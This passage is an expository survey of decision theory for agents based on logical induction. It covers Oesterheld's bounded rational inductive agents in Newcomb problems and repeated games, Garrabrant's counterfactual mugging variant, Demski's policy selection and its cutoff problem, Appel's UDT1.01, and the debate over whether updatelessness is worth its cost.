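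In general, the option's average payoff must match a computable mean, even on days selected by any method as fast as the agent. The condition depends on the agent's speed because the agent chooses when to run its tests. If it could predict the digits, it could test the hypothesis only on days when the digit was 0 and reject it unfairly. A companion theorem gives the same guarantee, with probability 1, for truly random, independent payoffs.

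### Newcomb's problem again

According to Oesterheld and colleagues, BRIAs generally agree with evidential decision theory, and the theorem on guaranteed payoffs implies that they learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is perfect, taking one box always pays the large prize, so a hypothesis that predicts this payoff for taking one box is correct.

The usual standard for learning from payoffs is to minimise regret, and it gives a different answer. Regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by following the best fixed adviser, with the payoff of each option held constant. Oesterheld and colleagues consider two options whose payoffs depend on the probability p that the agent takes the first. The first pays 0.25 + 0.5p, and the second pays 0.25p more. An agent that always takes the first gets 0.75 but has regret, because the second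 would have paid 1. An agent that always takes the second gets only 0.25 but has no regret. Minimising regret therefore requires the agent to always take the second option, even though this earns a third as much as always taking the first.

The BRIA's advantage disappears if the predictor can't foresee which hypothesis will win the auction. In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, taking one box pays 10p − 1 and taking both pays 10p, where p is the predictor's probability that the agent takes one box. Suppose the agent learns p before it chooses, and the payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A hypothesis that recommends both boxes and promises exactly what they pay always keeps its promise. By the theorem on guaranteed payoffs, the agent must then earn at least as much on average as it would by always taking both boxes at the announced values of p. Each day it takes one box, it earns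 1 less (before rescaling) than both boxes would have paid, so the share of such days tends to zero. If the predictor is calibrated, p also falls towards zero, and the agent ends up earning as little as LIEDT. Its tests of one-boxing mislead it just as LIEDT's exploration steps did, because the predictor doesn't expect them.

### Several agents in one game

When two BRIAs play the same game every day, many long-run outcomes are possible. A player's guaranteed payoff is the most it can be sure of getting by choosing a single action, whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, where cooperating costs $1 and gives the other player $10, this payoff is $0, because a player who defects gets at least $0 and one who cooperates may lose $1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their guaranteed payoff, there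 are two BRIAs whose long-run frequencies come as close to that pattern as one likes. No BRIA can earn less than its guaranteed payoff in the long run, provided that its class includes the simplest fixed hypotheses.

Two BRIAs can therefore cooperate and earn nearly $9 a day each. But they could also settle into a pattern where one always cooperates and earns $4 a day, while the other defects half the time and earns $9.50. Results of this kind, called folk theorems, are familiar from repeated games, where players cooperate because they fear later punishment. BRIAs care only about today's payoff, so fear of punishment can't explain their cooperation.

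The way the proof arranges the tests explains this. On most days both players cooperate, and each estimates that it will get, say, $8. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises $10 exceeds that estimate, so each player has to test it. Each does so only on rare days when the other also defects. The hypothesis then earns $0, its record falls by $10, and the agent has met the coverage condition. The agent never tests the hypothesis on a day when the other player cooperates, although defecting would then earn the promised $10.

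This shows that the two conditions permit cooperation, but not that two separately designed agents would find it, because the players in the proof coordinate their tests. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld explained that exact copies of the auction do learn to cooperate. If a defecting hypothesis wins in one auction, its copy wins in the other, so both earn only the payoff of mutual defection.

If the auctions differ, a hypothesis might defect on days when the other agent cooperates, for example by using the brightness of a pixel that the other agent doesn't look at. Oesterheld's experiments mostly ended in defection, though the hypotheses were simple and had no strategy for coordinating across the two auctions. He told AXRP that he was unsure whether cooperation could arise unless the auctions were near-copies of each other. He also said that one version of the paper instead derives Nash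 equilibria under further assumptions. Allowing hypotheses to request tests at matching times might help.

### How the criterion differs from logical induction

Both theories evaluate an agent against a class of computationally limited competitors, and both let the competitors specialise. A trader can choose to bet only on digits of π, and a hypothesis can promise 0 on every day outside its specialty. The main differences arise because an agent can observe the truth of a sentence it bet against, but not the payoff of an action it didn't take.

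| | Logical inductor | BRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Output | a price for every sentence | one action and an estimate of its payoff |
| Competitors | traders who buy and sell at the posted prices | hypotheses that recommend an action and promise a payoff |
| What the criterion forbids | unlimited plausible profits at limited risk | lasting overestimation, or endlessly rejecting a hypothesis without a failing record |
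| Feedback | eventually, every sentence with a proof or disproof | only the payoff of the chosen action |
| Trying a new competitor | a small stake barely moves the price | the agent must take the recommended action |
| Long-run behaviour | every price converges | good choices take up almost all days, but bad ones can recur forever |
| Consistency between beliefs | prices obey the laws of probability in the limit | no such guarantee |

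A BRIA could act as a forecaster by choosing, each day, the highest price it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. It would learn to name 50 cents on nearly all days. But Oesterheld says in the AXRP interview that it would also name every other available price infinitely often, because it has to keep testing the hypotheses that recommend them. A logical inductor can evaluate a dubious trader without moving its prices so far. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion could also guarantee coherent beliefs.

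The auction takes far less computation. A logical inductor has to find prices at which thousands of interdependent orders balance, while the auction only has to find the highest number on a list. If every hypothesis needs at most about n² steps on day n, the agent needs about n² · q(n), where q can grow as slowly as one likes. The agent only has to consider finitely many hypotheses each day, because those further down the list have no money yet.

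The agent can't run within the hypotheses' time limit, however. If it could, one of them could run the agent's program, recommend a different action and promise a payoff of 1. This hypothesis would promise more than the agent's estimate whenever that estimate was below 1, but the agent could never test it, because it always recommends an action the agent doesn't take. The proof assumes that the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1 on infinitely many days. The result also means that no hypothesis in the class can predict all the agent's choices. LIEDT and LICDT needed self-referential sentences to get this property.

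Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that a logical inductor combined with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build a BRIA. They prefer not to require randomisation, because a theory of choice should still apply when the environment can predict an agent's coin tosses.

### Plans that take several days

A natural extension would let the agent care about later payoffs. Oesterheld outlined one on the AXRP podcast, though he hadn't analysed it in detail. Each hypothesis would bid for the total future payoff, with later payoffs counting for less, and the winner would receive its money as the payoffs arrived.

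The winner controls only today's action, which makes plans that take several days risky. Suppose a plan gives no reward today and a reward of 1 tomorrow, and tomorrow's rewards are discounted by 10%. The plan is worth 0.9 if the same hypothesis can finish it. But if there is a 10% chance that an overoptimistic hypothesis wins tomorrow's auction and ruins the plan, it is worth only 0.81, and an accurate hypothesis has to bid less. Over a hundred days, the same daily risk would make almost any plan worthless. The risk shrinks as exploration becomes rarer, but a long plan is still exposed to it at every step.

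Oesterheld and colleagues mention that a combinatorial auction, which sells several decisions as one package, could optimise across decisions. The hypothesis that bought the package could carry out its plan without interruption, but the agent would be committed to that plan even if a better hypothesis appeared halfway through.

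## Why does learning from experience not produce updateless choices?

The agents described so far learn how much reward each action brings in situations like their current one. In some problems, an agent gets more reward if it also considers situations it knows it isn't in. Garrabrant listed the failure to do this as the second of two obstacles for decision theories based on logical inductors, after the agent's lack of evidence about actions it doesn't take.

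The standard example is counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100 and offer nothing in return. If it lands tails, they work out whether you would have paid after heads, and give you $1,000 if so. You get 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450 on average if you would pay, and nothing if you wouldn't. But by the time you hear the request, you know the coin landed heads, and paying loses you $100. EDT and CDT both recommend refusing at that point, although before the toss they would recommend a binding promise to pay.

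An updateless agent needs no such promise. It picks the policy that looked best before the toss and follows it, so it pays.

### A bit that the agent knows

In Garrabrant's version for logical inductors, a random bit b_n is 0 or 1 with equal probability each day, and the agent knows it before choosing between the five and the ten. A predictor has a much more powerful inductor, Q_n, but doesn't learn the bit until long afterwards. It can work out exactly what the agent would do for either value of the bit. The payoff is

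U_n = (A_n + 100 · b_n · Q_n(A_n = 5 | b_n = 0)) / 1000.

The ten always pays slightly more than the five. When the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large bonus if the predictor expects that it would have taken the five with a bit of 0. Leaving exploration aside, the four possible policies pay:

| Policy | Payoff when b = 0 | Payoff when b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the ten | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
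| Always take the five | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take the five if b = 0, the ten if b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take the ten if b = 0, the five if b = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

The agent learns the first policy. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus, so taking the five leaves it 0.005 worse off. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0. Its current action doesn't change that, so taking the five still leaves it 0.005 worse off. The agent correctly learns both facts by exploring.

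Exploration misled the agent in Newcomb's problem because the predictor couldn't foresee it, but this predictor can. If the agent had to choose before learning the bit, taking the five while exploring would earn the bonus on half of all days, so it would learn to take the five and would average about 0.055. It earns less than a fifth of that because it knows the bit.

Before learning the bit, the agent would pay up to 0.0475 a day to bind itself to the third policy. Garrabrant calls this a failure of reflective stability, because the agent would rather run on a different decision theory. He admits that the problem looks contrived but thinks the pattern is common. Someone who doesn't know a secret may still act as though they might, even if this hurts them socially, because acting the same way in both cases would help them keep a secret if they had one. Poker players also have to consider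 how they would have played the hands they weren't dealt.

### Why an inductor has no prior to return to

A Bayesian agent can solve the bit problem by ignoring what it has learned. Its prior gives each value of the bit a probability of one half, and it still has that prior after seeing the bit. It can compare the four policies using the prior, choose the third, and take the action that policy gives for today's bit.

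Garrabrant doesn't know how to do the same for logical facts. A Bayesian's later beliefs come from conditioning the prior, so the prior already covers everything the agent might observe. An inductor's prices come from trading, and its later prices aren't derived from its early ones by conditioning. One can rerun an inductor to an earlier day, but its beliefs on that day may be absurd, and its market may not yet include the sentences that matter. Garrabrant mentions universal inductors as an attempt to supply a proper prior, but says they don't work for this.

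His post *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* gives another reason the logical case is harder. An agent that is updateless about observations can write a simple policy for its later selves to follow without thinking. In the logical case, the later selves have done more mathematics and know things the early agent can't list, so the early agent has to choose a program more capable than itself and hand over control without fully understanding what the program will do.

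### Letting an early inductor choose the policy

Demski's proposal in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, from December 2017, is to use an early stage of the inductor as a substitute for the prior. Let f(n) be a day much earlier than n, such as the logarithm of n. On day n, the agent does the following:

1. It runs its inductor only up to day m = f(n).
2. It picks the policy p with the highest E_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p). A policy is a program that takes a later set of prices and returns an action. Occasionally the agent explores by picking a policy at random.
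3. It runs the inductor on to day n, gives the prices P_n to the chosen policy, and takes the action that comes out.

The formula refers to an unspecified day x because n may be too large for the early inductor to have sensible beliefs about. The set of policies grows over time so that it eventually includes the best one, but it has to grow slowly, or the agent would tend to pick policies that the early inductor had overrated.

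In Garrabrant's problem, the inductor on day f(n) doesn't yet know b_n, so it should learn to prefer the third policy, which reads the bit from the later prices and earns 0.0575. The agent still uses its knowledge of the bit, but it does so by following a policy it chose before it had that knowledge.

The method also makes the exploration steps unpredictable only to the inductor on day f(n). In Agent Simulates Predictor, a predictor that can run past that day knows which policy the agent has picked, even when the agent picked it at random. Exploratory one-boxing then earns the million, and the agent learns to take one box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure of one-boxing, the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes just under 5% of the time. Demski thinks this achieves what asymptotic decision theory was meant to, with the early inductor in place of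 the embedder. Because the early inductor doesn't know the prediction, it can treat the prediction as depending on the policy.

An agent that uses policy selection also refuses to pay in XOR Blackmail, since paying doesn't make the disaster rarer. In another of Demski's examples, a creator builds an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. Planting them is bad for the agent, but never existing would be worse. An agent that already knows it exists has no reason to plant them. If the early inductor doesn't yet know that the agent exists, it chooses a policy of planting. This solution fails if the agent's axioms include the fact that it exists, since it then knows this from the start.

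The method still fails on Troll Bridge because the early inductor eventually finds the troublesome proof. Demski was also unsure how two such agents would play against each other, especially if their cutoffs differed.

In a later addition to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski argues that from outside a decision problem, we can evaluate counterfactuals by swapping in different agents and seeing what each would get. An agent inside the problem can't do this because it is already a particular agent. It can recover most of the outside view by taking ordinary conditional expectations from an earlier stage of its beliefs. But each stage gives a different version of that view, and Demski sees nothing that makes any one version correct.

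### Where to put the cutoff

The agent pays in a counterfactual mugging over a digit of π only if the inductor on day f(n) can't yet predict the digit. A slower-growing f lets the agent pay when the digit is easier to compute, but then a less competent inductor chooses the policy. With f(n) = log₂ n, the agent's policy on day one million comes from about day 20. Taking the logarithm twice moves this back to about day 4. The logical induction criterion allows an inductor's prices to be absurd for the first billion days. An agent using a single logarithm would then rely on those prices until n had more than 300 million digits.

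Demski calls policy selection a dirty trick because it gives no guidance on choosing f, which sets the cutoff. If the cutoff is too late, the agent knows too much and loses the benefits of being updateless. If it is too early, the agent may give up real money for the sake of possibilities to which only an inductor with unreliable beliefs would assign significant probability.

Richard Ngo suggested in the comments that an even earlier inductor, on day f(f(n)), could decide how to use the one on day f(n). Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on the subject, replied that extra layers don't remove the trade-off, because the earliest layer still makes silly decisions. Someone could choose exactly the right information to use only by luck or by having already thought about all of it.

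### Beliefs about questions nobody has asked yet

Appel has worked on a related difficulty for an algorithm called UDT1.01. If a later agent defers to its earlier beliefs, the earlier agent must have beliefs about situations it never considered. An ordinary inductor has prices for only a limited number of sentences on any day, but there are exponentially many questions of the form "if I take this action in that situation, how much does it matter?"

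Appel proposes letting the early inductor answer questions as they arrive, with thinking time proportional to the length of the question. Suppose a mugger asks for $10 because the trillionth digit of π is even, and would have paid $100 if it had been odd. One trillion takes only 13 digits to write, so the early inductor has no time to compute the answer, and the agent pays. If the bet is on whether 206,892,346 is even, the inductor can tell almost at once, and the agent keeps its money. The agent also refuses if the mugger spends months describing the billionth digit as "one plus one plus one…", because that leaves enough time to compute the digit.

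To build such an inductor, Appel imagines a hotel with infinitely many floors, where every sentence of length k has a room on floor k. Traders start on the bottom floor with a limited sum of money and move up one floor at a time, taking whatever they haven't spent or set aside. On each floor, they can see only current and past prices for that floor and the floors below. Under these rules, calculating the price of any one sentence takes a finite amount of work, and no trader can overspend, even though it can bet on infinitely many sentences.

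The restriction causes several problems. Traders can no longer use the prices of long sentences to correct those of short ones, and Appel's argument that an agent would choose to adopt UDT1.01 relied on such trades. Traders can also push a sentence to an extreme price while risking almost nothing, so a trader with a few cents could convince the agent that some remote decision matters enormously. Appel thinks an auction would help, since bidders have to put down real money, but hasn't worked out how to build one in. Finally, prices for extremely long sentences will be useless on most days, because a trader that corrects them must wait a very long time to get its money back and so can act only rarely. Appel concludes that a distant later agent should ignore early beliefs about its situation and consult a more recent version of itself.

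Two recent papers address related problems. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a Bayesian agent that is uncertain which program it is running, and so can treat its own action as evidence about similar agents without logical counterfactuals. It still chooses single actions by conditioning on them, as evidential decision theory does. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares whole policies, including in Newcomb-like environments, but it updates its beliefs after every observation and then compares the policies again. Its uncertainty is about the environment, so it does not supply the missing prior over mathematics.

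### Is updatelessness worth its cost?

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski still thought it wise to be updateless about observations, but no longer about logic, because an agent finds out which policies are good by thinking, and thinking is a kind of updating. He was uncomfortable with this position because he doubted that uncertainty about observations can be cleanly separated from uncertainty about logic.

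Being updateless has a bigger downside when other agents are involved. In the game of chicken, an updateless driver can commit to going straight, and a driver who responds to that commitment will swerve. But if both drivers are updateless, each wants to commit before learning anything about the other, in what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision", and they may well crash. Drivers who learn from past games have a better chance of settling on an arrangement that suits both.

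Demski's *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* (2024) argues from the example of a mugger who returns every week. Each time, the mugger asks for $100 and cites the same original coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the mugger would have paid $10,000 a week. Under the prior, paying is worth an average of $4,950 a week, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, having paid $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed. Some readers did not share this reaction and thought the agent should keep paying.

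Demski's other example doesn't depend on that feeling. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to a world run by lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings everywhere else. The agent finds itself on Earth. An ordinary Bayesian would disregard the lizards, but an updateless agent still refuses counterfactual muggings to earn their reward. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior contains many such worlds. A reader objected that other imaginary worlds would reward the opposite behaviour. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but didn't expect the opposing rewards to cancel out completely.

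Another reader pointed out that an updateless agent can still choose a policy of finding out the facts and acting on them. Suppose it thinks rainbows and puppies are equally likely to be the valuable thing, and it can find out which is. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. Making whichever turns out to be valuable averages 95, while always making rainbows averages 50, so the agent investigates. Demski replied that this requires each hypothesis to assign value only to what happens in the world where it is true. If the rainbow hypothesis assigns rainbows the same value in both worlds, and the puppy hypothesis does the same for puppies, always making rainbows averages 100, so the agent makes rainbows whatever it discovers.

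The agent could guarantee learning by choosing its policy using its beliefs from day f(t), where f(t) may lag far behind the present but must grow without limit, as in policy selection. Such an agent would pay the weekly mugger for a while, then stop once the beliefs it was using included the result of the toss. Demski describes the rule mainly to show how easily an updateless agent can refuse to learn, and doesn't necessarily endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

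The obvious objection to updating is that any agent that updates will want to rewrite itself into one that doesn't, as in the bit problem. Demski answers that nobody has proved that an updateless agent wouldn't want to rewrite itself too. One reader suspected that it would, because a decision made later may correlate with different facts from a decision made now, and the earlier agent might not want its successor to act on those correlations.

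In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto grants that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that only wants to maximise expected value by its current prior, but he thinks such agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they would be stuck with bad priors and coordinate poorly with one another. Demski hopes for a compromise in which an agent accepts a repeated mugging only some of the time, as if its possible selves had bargained over how much each should sacrifice for the others. A commenter under his 2024 post replied that this only divides the decisions between updating and not updating. For any single piece of information, the agent must still either use it or give up its benefits, without knowing in advance which will turn out better.
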